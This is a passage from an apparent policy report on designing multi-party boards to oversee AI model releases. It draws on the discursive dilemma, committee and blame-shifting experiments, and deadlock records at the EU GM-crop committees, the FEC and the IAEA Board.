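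The evidence suggests that the disorder is real but far from inevitable. Schillemans and Bovens looked for it in the Dutch agencies and did not find paralysis. They saw more sign of empty ritual. The people they interviewed insisted that the boards were influential but struggled to give an example, and the boards hardly ever used their formal sanctions. (There is an innocent explanation, which is that the boards gave their advice before the managers had settled on a plan, so their influence left little trace.)

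In *Conflictual Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of public agencies in seven countries. Nearly all answered to several important forums, but only about half thought those forums wanted conflicting things. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic scenarios that varied the number of forums and the conflict between their demands. Both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, and conflict had the stronger effect.

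Having many constituencies may do little harm if they want roughly the same thing. That is unlikely in a multi-party AI body, whose founders include companies, governments and campaigners because these groups want different things.

### A decision without a reason

A board can fail to explain itself even if its members are honest and have no sponsors. Suppose a board of three must halt a model if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate, and must otherwise leave it alone. The members study the evidence and reach these conclusions:

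| Member | Dangerous capability? | Inadequate safeguards? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. If the board publishes all three majority views, it says that the model is dangerous, its safeguards are inadequate, the charter requires a halt in such cases, and there will be no halt. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

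If the board voted only on the halt, the model would stay on the market by two votes to one, but the board would have no shared reason to give. Ben thinks the safeguards work and Carla thinks there is nothing to guard against, so the company would not know what it had got right. If the board instead voted on the two findings and let the charter determine the rest, it would halt the model for clear reasons, although two of its three members oppose a halt. Because the two procedures give opposite results, whoever chooses between them also decides whether the model is halted.

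Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes three employees who judge a proposed pay sacrifice by several criteria. Each criterion has majority support, but every employee rejects the proposal. Similarly, if an AI board could order a halt only when three criteria were met, and each of its three members thought a different one was unmet, voting on each criterion separately would produce a halt that no member wanted.

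The dilemma may not be rare. If three members each answered both questions by tossing a coin, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. It can be almost certain on a large board. If each member has a 60% chance of affirming each finding and judges the two independently, about 60% of members will affirm each finding but only about 36% will affirm both.

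A board avoids the problem if its members differ only in how worried they are. If Carla had affirmed neither finding, the majority would have affirmed the capability, rejected the claim about safeguards and consistently opposed a halt. The problem arises when members worry about different things, as people with different expertise often do.

### Treating the board as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, count all members equally, treat every question the same way and still always produce a full set of consistent answers. A designer has to give up at least one of these. Voting only on the findings gives up equal treatment of questions, because the board never votes on whether to halt.

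Their remedy is to treat the group as an agent in its own right, which has to keep its judgments consistent as a person does. After each vote, the members would check the result against the board's earlier decisions and, if the two conflict, choose which to revise. The board can then state its reasons and stand by them in the next case, even when they differ from what most members think. In *Collective Wisdom*, List explains that a group can do this only if it has an organized way to form joint judgments, such as a voting procedure, which expert panels have and a crowd of pedestrians lacks.

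Holding the group responsible also gives outsiders someone to blame. If a board halts a model that none of its members wanted to halt, and the halt proves to be a serious mistake, every member can say that she answered each question honestly and opposed the result. Pettit calls this a problem of no hands, in which the group is responsible but no member is, so if we don't hold the group responsible, we hold nobody responsible.

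The obvious objection is that individuals can hide behind the group. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that theorists have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. Thompson accepts holding organizations responsible, but not organizations alone, because individuals still have to bear the penalties and carry out the reforms.

Members can also abuse the procedure by voting against what they believe. Ben opposes a halt but believes the model has a dangerous capability. If the board votes on the findings, he can prevent the halt by denying the capability, because the finding that the model has it then fails by two votes to one. The board still publishes the consistent reasons that the procedure was supposed to provide, but one of them is a false statement about the model. Requiring Ben to explain his vote on each finding would at least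 make it harder for him to lie.

The remedy does not require anyone to believe that boards have minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and concludes that the dilemma bears on how to design institutions but not on what groups are. This conclusion fits well with Thompson's approach. Each member answers for her own findings, and the people who designed the procedure answer for how it combines them.

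### When blame is too clear

Giving each decision a single named owner would remove most of these difficulties, because there would be one set of reasons and one person to question. But an owner who expects to take all the blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

In the earlier example with nine members, a missed halt was twenty times as bad as a needless one, so a 5% chance that a halt was warranted was enough to justify it. If one official made the decision instead and would lose her job for either mistake, the two errors would be equally bad for her, and she would halt a model only if the chance that a halt was warranted was above 50%. If she would lose her job only for a missed halt, she would halt any model she had the slightest doubt about. She is fully accountable in both cases but makes poor decisions. Her incentives match the public's only if a missed halt is also twenty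 times as bad for her as a needless one, which would be hard to write into an employment contract.

Schillemans and Bovens note the wider concern that constant fault-finding makes public managers less willing to take risks or try improvements. Flinders (2023) even asks in *Loss of Balance* whether accountability can be bad for democracy.

Publishing each board member's vote makes it harder to hide behind the group, but it also makes dissent riskier. A member who casts the only vote to halt a model will look foolish if the model proves harmless, but if all nine members miss a danger, they share the blame. A member worried about her reputation may therefore wait to see how the others are leaning, and the board then loses the independent judgments that made nine members better than one.

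## Experiments: how people decide and assign blame in committees

### Whether committees are slower

The economist Alan Blinder left the committee that sets American interest rates thinking that committees "tend to be inertial". Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this idea on students, mostly Princeton undergraduates. In one experiment, 100 students watched a computer draw balls from an imaginary urn that began half blue and half red. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one color, and the player had to say which color. Players earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw between the change and their answer. A board reading incident reports about an AI model faces a similar choice between acting now and waiting for more evidence.

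In the other experiment, students who had taken an economics course set interest rates for a simulated economy. They had to keep unemployment and inflation near target despite a hidden shock early in each game. In each experiment, participants played both alone and in groups of five, and each group played half its rounds under majority rule and half under unanimity.

| Measure | Alone | Five, by majority | Five, unanimous |
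|---|---|---|---|
| Urn: draws between the change and the answer | 6.40 | 6.85 | 6.34 |
| Urn: correct answers | 84.3% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Economy: quarters between the shock and the first rate change | 2.45 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Economy: average score out of 100 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 88.6 |

The groups needed about as much evidence as individuals did, and they made better decisions. Requiring unanimity did not slow them down. Blinder and Morgan found it hard to tell by watching which voting rule a group was using, because once three or four members agreed, the others agreed too almost immediately.

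These results are weaker evidence for fast committees than they look. Blinder and Morgan counted draws and quarters rather than minutes, and they were "quite certain" that groups took more time than individuals. An AI board might therefore need no more warnings than a single official before it acts, but the experiments can't show how long it would discuss each warning or how long warnings would wait for a meeting. The students also shared a goal, and nobody earned more if the group got the answer wrong, so it was easy to go along with the group. A company's nominee on an AI board has a reason to hold out when the other members want to halt that company's model.

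### Whether committees decide better

In 1997, the British government moved control of interest rates from a single minister to a committee. Three Bank of England economists later ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005, *Committees Versus Individuals*). The students played four rounds alone, then eight in committees of five, then four more alone. In the committee rounds, the computer set the interest rate at the median of the five votes.

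Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. This gap exaggerates the benefit of committees, because the individual average includes the students' first attempts, when they were still learning the game. Individuals averaged 51 in the last four solo rounds, so 17 points is a fairer estimate. The committees did slightly better than their best member's average over all the solo rounds, but not better than the best member in the last four. Matching the best member is still useful, since founders of a board can't know in advance who that will be.

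Part of the gain came from voting itself. Extreme votes have little effect on a median, so one or two confused members could do little damage. Some individuals scored hundreds of points below zero in a round, while the worst committee score was about minus 2. For a body whose worst mistakes do far more harm than its ordinary ones, avoiding disasters could matter more than improving average performance.

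Lombardelli and colleagues were surprised to find that discussion didn't help. Committees whose members could talk scored 67, and those whose members could only see one another's votes scored 69, a difference small enough to be chance. Earlier trials with the Bank's own staff had given a different result, perhaps because experts have more to tell each other. This experiment used students playing a simple game, so it is a poor guide to whether a security specialist can teach a lawyer something about a frontier model.

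Committees also changed interest rates less than individuals did. About 92% of individuals varied rates more than a near-optimal rule would have, compared with 9% of committees. Lombardelli and colleagues suggested that committees might naturally act gradually, but did not test this. Gradual changes suit interest rates, but a board that must either halt a model or leave it running may not have an intermediate option.

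*Leadership in Groups*, a follow-up also by Blinder and Morgan, varied the size of the group and whether it had a leader. Groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than those without one. Unlike the students, who were already together, a real board needs somebody to decide that a warning can't wait for the next meeting, so a chair may still be worth having.

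### Whether people vote against their own evidence

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, tested the theory that a unanimity rule leads jurors to vote strategically. Participants each received private information about which of two answers was correct, then voted in groups of three or six under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand.

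Under unanimity, subjects voted strategically, roughly as the theory predicts. To see why group size matters, suppose that each juror's information is right 70% of the time, that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The theory then predicts that a juror whose information points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six. The chance of convicting an innocent person rises from 14% to 19% as the jury grows from three jurors to six. If jurors voted honestly, it would fall from 3% to less than 0.1%.

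One objection is that experimenters usually tell participants exactly how reliable their information is, but real jurors aren't told this. Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld those figures in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, and participants still voted strategically.

Blinder and Morgan's groups showed no sign of the problem, probably because all five members watched the same balls and had nothing to infer from one another's votes. An AI board falls in between, because its members read the same developer's report but a biologist and a security engineer will notice different things in it. If the founders require unanimity for a halt, they can't assume that every member will vote on her own judgment. These experiments don't show how many members won't, because the participants shared an interest in the right answer and board members may not.

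### When no single vote seems to matter

A member can also ignore her own judgment because she thinks the result is already settled. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy mouse. (A laboratory had planned to kill all the mice anyway, so every refusal saved one, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

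Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Anyone who took the €10 kept it, but if any member took it, all eight mice died. In the end, 58.6% of group members took the money, and every mouse died. The journal version, by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), has the same main result.

The participants' beliefs fit the explanation that people excused themselves because they expected someone else to choose the killing. A participant who rated the chance that her choice would decide the outcome ten percentage points higher was about eight points less likely to take the money. Because people might adjust such beliefs to justify what they have done, Falk and Szech asked uninvolved observers to predict behavior in a second experiment, and their predictions closely resembled the participants' beliefs.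 Even among participants who saw no chance that their choice would matter, about 18% refused the €10.

In that second experiment, 481 people could keep €10 or give it up so that a children's cancer charity received €15. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation, 58.3% kept it. When members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% kept it, largely because hardly anyone gave up the money once someone else had cancelled the donation. Group members then learned how their group had done, and everyone played again. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 points in the groups that chose simultaneously and 14.2 points in those that chose in turn, but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

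The voting rule probably caused more of the mouse deaths than the change in people's attitudes did. The mice survived only if all eight group members refused the money. If each member had a 46% chance of taking it, as people did when deciding alone, all eight would refuse only 0.7% of the time, so almost every group would have lost its mice even if being in a group had changed nobody's mind. If the rule had instead required all eight to agree to the killing, the mice would have died 0.2% of the time.

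An AI board that let any one member approve a release would therefore be dangerous even if its members were no worse than anyone else. Few founders would choose this rule openly, but a company that can pick which of several reviewers to ask operates under nearly the same rule. Falk and Szech recommend holding members individually responsible and avoiding rules that let the least scrupulous person decide for everyone. But in their experiments the harm was certain and the payment was personal and in cash. A board member usually faces an uncertain harm and receives nothing directly for her vote, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

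### Passing the blame along

Outsiders' reactions matter too, because a member who expects to escape blame has less reason to be careful. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied whether people can avoid punishment by letting someone else decide. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with a decider, a deputy and two recipients. The decider could divide 20 points equally, or give himself and the deputy nine each and the recipients one each. He could also let the deputy choose between these two splits. One recipient, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

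| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated, and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider could only be fair or delegate, and the deputy chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The decider left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who delegated avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair result. They seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when the recipients could not punish, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating also earned deciders the most, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, deciders delegated more as they gained experience, and recipients did not start punishing them more for it.

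Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version, the overall chance of an unfair split was about 39%, and it rose to 40% once a decider had delegated. If recipients knew these figures, the delegating decider would deserve only about 2% of the blame under this measure, because the deputy's choice accounted for nearly all of the increase. But the decider received about a quarter of the pair's total punishment. The measure predicted punishment better than the other explanations they tested, such as dislike of unequal outcomes, but recipients evidently also resented the decider for passing up the chance to be fair.

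A government or company that gives an unpopular decision to a like-minded board could similarly get the result it wants and leave the board with most of the blame. The board may not need real power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Oexl and Grossman let deciders act through an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, and those who did were still punished less than those who acted directly. An advisory committee that can't block a decision might therefore still shield a company from blame. Members who resign in public, as most of Axon's ethics board did over Taser-equipped drones, take that protection away.

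In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that where there was room to shift blame, delegating only the announcement of bad news to a spokesperson led recipients to punish both the decider and the spokesperson more heavily. They attribute this to how the spokespersons worded the news.

### Blaming the deciding vote

These delegation games have one decider at a time, but on a board several people vote. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015), in *Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting*, had three people vote in turn on how to divide money between themselves and recipients, who had no vote but could then punish individual voters. The recipients punished a voter more for an unpopular result if her vote was pivotal, and some voters seemed to avoid this by voting so that the decision fell to a later voter.

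On a board that votes aloud around the table, the early speakers could do the same. A simultaneous ballot would prevent this, because no member would vote after another. But members could still hope that their colleagues will supply the sixth vote for a halt.

However, a 2023 Hamburg thesis, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, did not replicate the extra punishment for pivotal voters. Punishment depended instead on how unkind the vote was. Since one study found the effect and another did not, founders should not count on the public to single out the deciding vote. It may be better if the public doesn't, since a lopsided vote has no pivotal voter to punish.

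The thesis also reports that voters who chose the default received less punishment, but this pattern did not hold once the analysis accounted for other motives for punishment. If the pattern did hold for oversight bodies, members would have a personal reason to do nothing.

### Why people want to share responsibility

El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019), in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions*, argue that people join group decisions partly to protect themselves, because sharing a difficult choice reduces stress, regret if it goes badly, and the punishment each person can expect. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly circumstantial, because few experiments have directly tested why people prefer to decide together. A preprint, *Deciding for others alters metacognition, leading to responsibility aversion*, adds that people feel less confident in a decision when it affects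 someone else, which makes them less willing to take responsibility for it.

This protection could help or harm an AI board. Nine people who share the risk may order a halt that a single official would avoid for fear of losing her job. But sharing the risk also makes them more comfortable approving a release without reading the file. The problem of many hands arises partly because people choose to share responsibility.

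### Judging the reasoning or the result

One possible remedy is to judge members on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological evidence in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that making people justify themselves does not reliably improve their judgment. It helps most when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reasoned, and whose opinion they don't know. People tend to move toward what the audience wants if they know it, and to defend what they have already done if they learn of the audience only after committing themselves.

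Judging people only on results can also make them stick with a failing decision, because reversing it would confirm that they made a mistake. People who expect to defend their reasoning tend to weigh the evidence more evenly.

The trade association's nominee meets few of these conditions. She knows what her sponsor hopes to hear, and her sponsor cares about the result. Members would come much closer to meeting the conditions if a reviewer with no stake in the release asked each of them for written reasons before the vote. Publishing reasons after the vote is less effective, because members can invent them once they know how it went.

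But judging people on outcomes sometimes works better than judging them on process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months. Forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who were accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. Those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, and forecasters accountable for both got some of each benefit.

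Forecasters answer many questions and soon find out whether they were right, but a board might decide only four serious cases in a year. A member who tosses a coin would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time, while a member who judges correctly three times out of four would fail to do so 26% of the time. It would be hard to tell the two apart from one year's results. And when a board halts a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done. With so few clear outcomes, a board has to rely more on judging the reasoning behind decisions, though members should still answer for repeated bad results.

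### From students to delegates

The participants in these experiments played for little money. In the Zurich game, the decider earned about $10 more from an unfair split than from a fair one. A frontier developer could lose billions of dollars from a halt, and it can spend some of that money trying to prevent one, on lawyers, lobbyists and the future careers of board members. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they also give board members more reason to avoid blame and developers more reason to influence votes.

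The students also kept their own winnings and reported to nobody, so they lost nothing by giving way. A delegate may agree with her colleagues and still vote against them because her government told her to, and if she gives way, she has to explain why to her government. This is the main reason to doubt that a multi-party board would reach consensus as quickly as Blinder and Morgan's groups did.

Delegates also meet the same colleagues for years. Bartling and Fischbacher reshuffled their groups after every round, so nobody could return a favor or hold a grudge. Members of a standing board can trade a vote on one model for a vote on the next. Familiarity may build enough trust for them to admit doubts, or it may make them reluctant to embarrass a friend. The charity groups stayed together for their second round and behaved worse, but two rounds in an afternoon are little evidence of how people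 behave after years together.

Secrecy matters most when applying the blame experiments to an AI board. The Zurich recipients could target their punishment because they saw who had delegated the decision and who had made it. An AI board will handle security flaws and trade secrets, so it may keep its evidence and votes confidential. The public would then know only that the board had reviewed a model and that the model stayed on the market. These experiments can't show whether people would blame everyone on the board, the chair or nobody.

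## Voting records: deadlock in bodies that must agree

Outside the laboratory, three older bodies have long voting records and members who speak for a government or belong to a party: the European Union (EU) committees that vote on genetically modified crops, the US Federal Election Commission, and the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of them oversees AI. They differ in how many members must agree and in what happens when too few do.

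### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Before a genetically modified (GM) crop can go on sale in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority assesses its safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts an authorization and puts it to a committee with a representative from every member state. The committee decides by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

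The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) describes three possible results of a vote. The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority votes in favor, and may not adopt it if a qualified majority votes against. Without a qualified majority either way, the result is "no opinion". On matters of health and safety, the draft then goes to an appeal committee, to which the same governments send more senior officials. If the appeal committee has no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft alone.

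As of 2017, the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM authorization in either committee. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten drafts on GM food and feed that the Commission adopted in 2024, all of which got "no opinion" in the first committee and again on appeal. The other committees on health and food safety issued 1,066 positive opinions that year and never deadlocked.

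Better evidence about each crop might not have helped. In *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015) analyzed votes on 50 GM crops between 2003 and 2015. The country casting the vote explained most of the results, and the crop's characteristics and intended use had no apparent effect. In *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, Mühlböck and Tosun (2017) traced the national positions to public opinion, party politics and the interests of particular industries. If delegates to an AI board similarly voted according to whether they liked AI, a model's test results would make little difference.

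Despite the deadlock, the Commission adopted the ten drafts 67 to 135 days after the first failed vote. The appeal and the Commission's own deliberations took up that time. The larger problem was that nobody accepted responsibility for the result.

Abstentions were part of the reason, because a state that abstains supports neither side but still counts in the totals used to calculate the 55% and the 65%. In 2017 the EU had 28 members, so a qualified majority needed 16 states. If 13 states voted for a crop, seven voted against and eight abstained, the result was "no opinion", even though almost two-thirds of the votes cast were in favor. The committees also kept each state's vote confidential, so a government could abstain, let the Commission authorize the crop, and tell voters at home that Brussels had done it.

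Sometimes the governments left the Commission to decide even when most of them had taken a side. DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* (2017) reported that in March 2017 most states voted against letting farmers grow two types of GM maize, but fell short of the qualified majority needed to block it.

The Commission's president complained in 2016 that Parliament and the member states "forced" it to decide when they could not. This was partly true, because a company that applies for an authorization has a right to an answer, and an EU court had faulted the Commission for failing to pursue an application after a "no opinion" vote. But since 2011 the Commission had been free to refuse the authorization.

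### The attempt to end the blame game

In February 2017 the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee. It would count only the states that voted for or against, provided that more than half of all states did so. It would publish how each state voted. After a "no opinion" result, it could call a second meeting with ministers present, or ask the Council, where national ministers meet, for a non-binding opinion.

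In the example above, the 13 supporters would have made up 65% of the 20 participating states, so the crop would have passed if they also represented enough of the population. Greenpeace's *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame* objected that a small number of countries could then approve a product. The arithmetic supports this, since only 15 of the 28 states would have had to take part, and nine of those could have been enough.

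Greenpeace also thought that the proposal would help the Commission make bad decisions without taking the blame. Verfassungsblog's *No More Blame Game* (2017) argued instead that the Commission was right to refuse sole blame for decisions that governments had helped to make. Publishing the votes would have served both sides by showing outsiders which governments supported a crop, opposed it or abstained.

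The European Parliament amended the proposal by 429 votes to 85, with 182 abstentions, according to its *Mechanisms for control by Member States*. The member states and the Council's lawyers strongly opposed giving the Council a role because they read the treaties as leaving control of such decisions to the states individually. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was abandoning the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025). The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) formally withdrew it that October, along with a 2015 proposal to let individual states ban GM food and feed.

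The reform was meant to break a deadlock, but it failed because governments deadlocked over it. This is much as Scharpf's joint-decision trap would predict, since they had to approve a change that would have exposed them. The secrecy may end anyway. European Law Blog mentions recent court rulings on the Commission's duty to give access to the positions individual states take in committee.

### The Federal Election Commission

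Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce the laws on campaign money. It has six seats, which Democrats and Republicans have traditionally divided equally. It needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a fine, write a rule or give a candidate formal legal advice. If fewer than four commissioners vote for enforcement, the commission imposes no penalty.

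Congress chose this structure to guard against partisan enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*. A party that controlled the commission could investigate its opponents shortly before an election and drop the case afterward. The four-vote rule prevents this because a party has at most three commissioners and needs at least one other vote to act.

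In the four years ending in 2007, the commission deadlocked on 1% of its 2,600 enforcement votes, The Washington Times (2012) reported. In the next four years it voted on only 760 suspected violations and deadlocked on more than 13%. Deadlocks rose from about 26 to about 100, while the number of votes fell by 71%. The rule had not changed, so it cannot explain the rise by itself.

The figures are higher for the share of enforcement cases in which the commission deadlocked on at least one alleged violation. Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner, calculated that this share rose from 4.2% in 2006 to 37.5% in 2016. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites her figures. Over the same period, civil penalties fell from $5.6 million a year to $595,000. One large fine can greatly change an annual total, so comparing only these two years may exaggerate the fall.

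Nine Republican former FEC commissioners denied that deadlocks had become more common and blamed the complaints on activists who had not got their way, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop. The Workshop also quotes a peer-reviewed study that found deadlocks "skyrocketing". In a reply to a House committee, Republican members of the FEC pointed out that deadlock rates vary widely with the period and the kinds of votes an analyst includes. Commissioners had agreed nearly every time in cases they resolved by tally vote alone, without discussion in a closed session. Both sides can be right, because a commission can agree on hundreds of routine cases and deadlock on most of the important ones.

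The four-vote rule is harder to defend as neutral between the parties. Ravel and another former commissioner, Trevor Potter, complained to Congress that Republican commissioners largely refused to enforce the law against anybody, including other Republicans. If so, the rule served its original purpose, since nobody was using the commission to persecute opponents. But it favors members who want less enforcement in general, because they need only three votes to block a case, while their colleagues need four to pursue one.

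The same arithmetic makes it hard to loosen the rules formally unless a member votes with the other party. By 2024, one Democrat had begun voting with the three Republicans to roll back limits on how politicians and political groups raise and spend money, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). Ending a deadlock therefore doesn't always lead to stricter oversight.

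### When there are too few members to vote

The FEC fails more completely when it loses its four-member quorum than when it deadlocks. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Holman and Winchester, noted that it lost its quorum in September 2019. The commission lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025, after one Republican left in January for a job with the vice president, President Trump removed a Democrat a few weeks later, and a second Republican resigned in April. A third Republican left in October, leaving two Democrats.

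The commission has not resolved an enforcement case or approved a new fine since May 2025, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Over the preceding year it had resolved 180 cases, with penalties totaling roughly $1 million. Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. When two members of Congress asked it in July 2026 to help keep AI chatbots from misinforming voters, one of the remaining commissioners replied that the commission could not proceed.

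When the FEC cannot act, people who want to obey the law also suffer, while others take advantage. A Republican congresswoman asked whether she could spend campaign money on childcare during votes, and the agency could not tell her. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs a group that wants stronger enforcement, told CBS News that he sees more "boundary-pushing" than usual, but added that the agency rarely acted quickly even with all its members.

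Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate did not give them a hearing until November, two weeks after his party lost its majority in the midterm elections. Republican former commissioners warned that the new Democratic majority might block the nominees indefinitely (Greenwood, 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). A Senate committee approved the nominees on December 1 and sent them to the full Senate. By then, nearly a third of the pending cases were close to the five-year legal time limit (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), after which a delay can permanently decide a case without a vote.

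If the Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have two Democrats and two Republicans, and any one of them could block any decision that requires four votes. An AI board with a fixed number of required votes would have the same weakness. Whoever appoints its members could make it stricter, more lenient or unable to act by leaving seats empty, without changing its charter.

### Iran and the atomic energy agency's Board

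The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 member governments. Most decisions need only a majority of the members who vote for or against, so abstaining does not help to block them. If the Board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the next step is to report the country to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If the Board decides nothing, inspectors continue as best they can and the country faces no penalty from the Board.

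In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, about three years later, and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006.

There is a good case that this was diplomacy. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which agreed in 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment and accepted a wider suspension in 2004. The threat of a referral gave Iran a reason to keep talking, and the Europeans would lose that threat once the Board made the referral. The Board made its finding in September 2005, a month after Iran restarted uranium conversion, and referred Iran within weeks of its resuming enrichment work in January 2006.

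Diplomacy seems to explain the timing of the referral better than paralysis does, because the Board moved quickly once the talks broke down. But the Board could use the same explanation for any delay, and an outsider would struggle to test it. The case for paralysis is that the Board had to judge whether Iran had broken its obligations, and it knew by late 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years. The United States wanted a referral then but lacked the support of its allies. Some governments were waiting for the talks, while others did not want a confrontation.

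The second round is harder to excuse. On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Three months earlier, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, it had passed a milder resolution without a referral that Western officials had discussed. By then the agency could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. It had earlier estimated that Iran held about 441 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further.

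Even so, the 15 months may have made little difference. Russia and China can veto action in the Security Council, and both voted against the referral. A board that can act by simple majority is still weak if the penalty depends on another body where opponents can veto it.

Acting can also have harmful consequences. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Iran's foreign minister pointed out that the attacks began within 24 hours of the June 2025 finding and asked whether the agency was providing political cover for them. The timing does not prove that the finding led to the attacks. But members who suspect that others will use a finding for their own purposes have a reason to hesitate, even if they think the finding is correct.

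### The same votes under different rules

The Board's votes can be used to compare the three decision rules. Apart from its population test, the EU's rule requires the votes of 55% of all members, which would be 20 of the Board's 35. The FEC requires four votes out of six, or two-thirds of all members, which would be 24 of the 35.

| Board vote on Iran | For, against, abstaining | Majority of votes cast | 55% of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
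|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005, non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| February 2006, referral | 27–3–5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| June 2025, non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| June 2026, demand for information | 21–3–10 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| September 2026, referral | 23–3–8 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

No more than three members opposed any of these resolutions, yet four of the five would have failed under the proportion of votes the FEC requires, because other members abstained. Under a stricter rule, the sponsors would probably have lobbied harder or softened the text, so fewer might have failed. Still, a board's founders should decide how abstentions count as carefully as they choose the required majority.

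The consequences of deadlock also differ. In the EU, the Commission can authorize the crop; at the FEC, the accused goes unpunished; and at the atomic energy agency, the country under investigation gains time. An AI board that copied the EU's arrangement would always produce a decision, but its members could leave the difficult ones to someone else.

Publicity does not guarantee accountability either. Outsiders have counted the FEC's deadlocks for years, but this has not ended them. The atomic energy agency's Board meets in private, but diplomats told reporters the result of the September 2026 vote and named the three countries that voted against. The EU's governments had the most secrecy, and they fought a reform that would have reduced it.

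### Matters that never come to a vote

Voting records omit matters that nobody brought to a vote, which can make a body look better than it is. The table above shows no failed Board resolution on Iran, although the Board took three years to make its first finding. The FEC has had no deadlocks since May 2025, its worst period, because it has been unable to vote.

The EU committee that handles the release of GM organisms into the environment met twice in 2024 and held no votes, according to the European Commission. The figures don't show why. Perhaps no application was ready, or officials saw no point in another deadlock.

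Suppose an AI board's staff find 100 models that might warrant a halt. They drop 30 because they know too few members would vote for one, and the board deadlocks on seven of the other 70. The official deadlock rate is 10%, but the board has failed to decide on 37 of the 100. If more timid staff had dropped all 37, the official rate would be zero.

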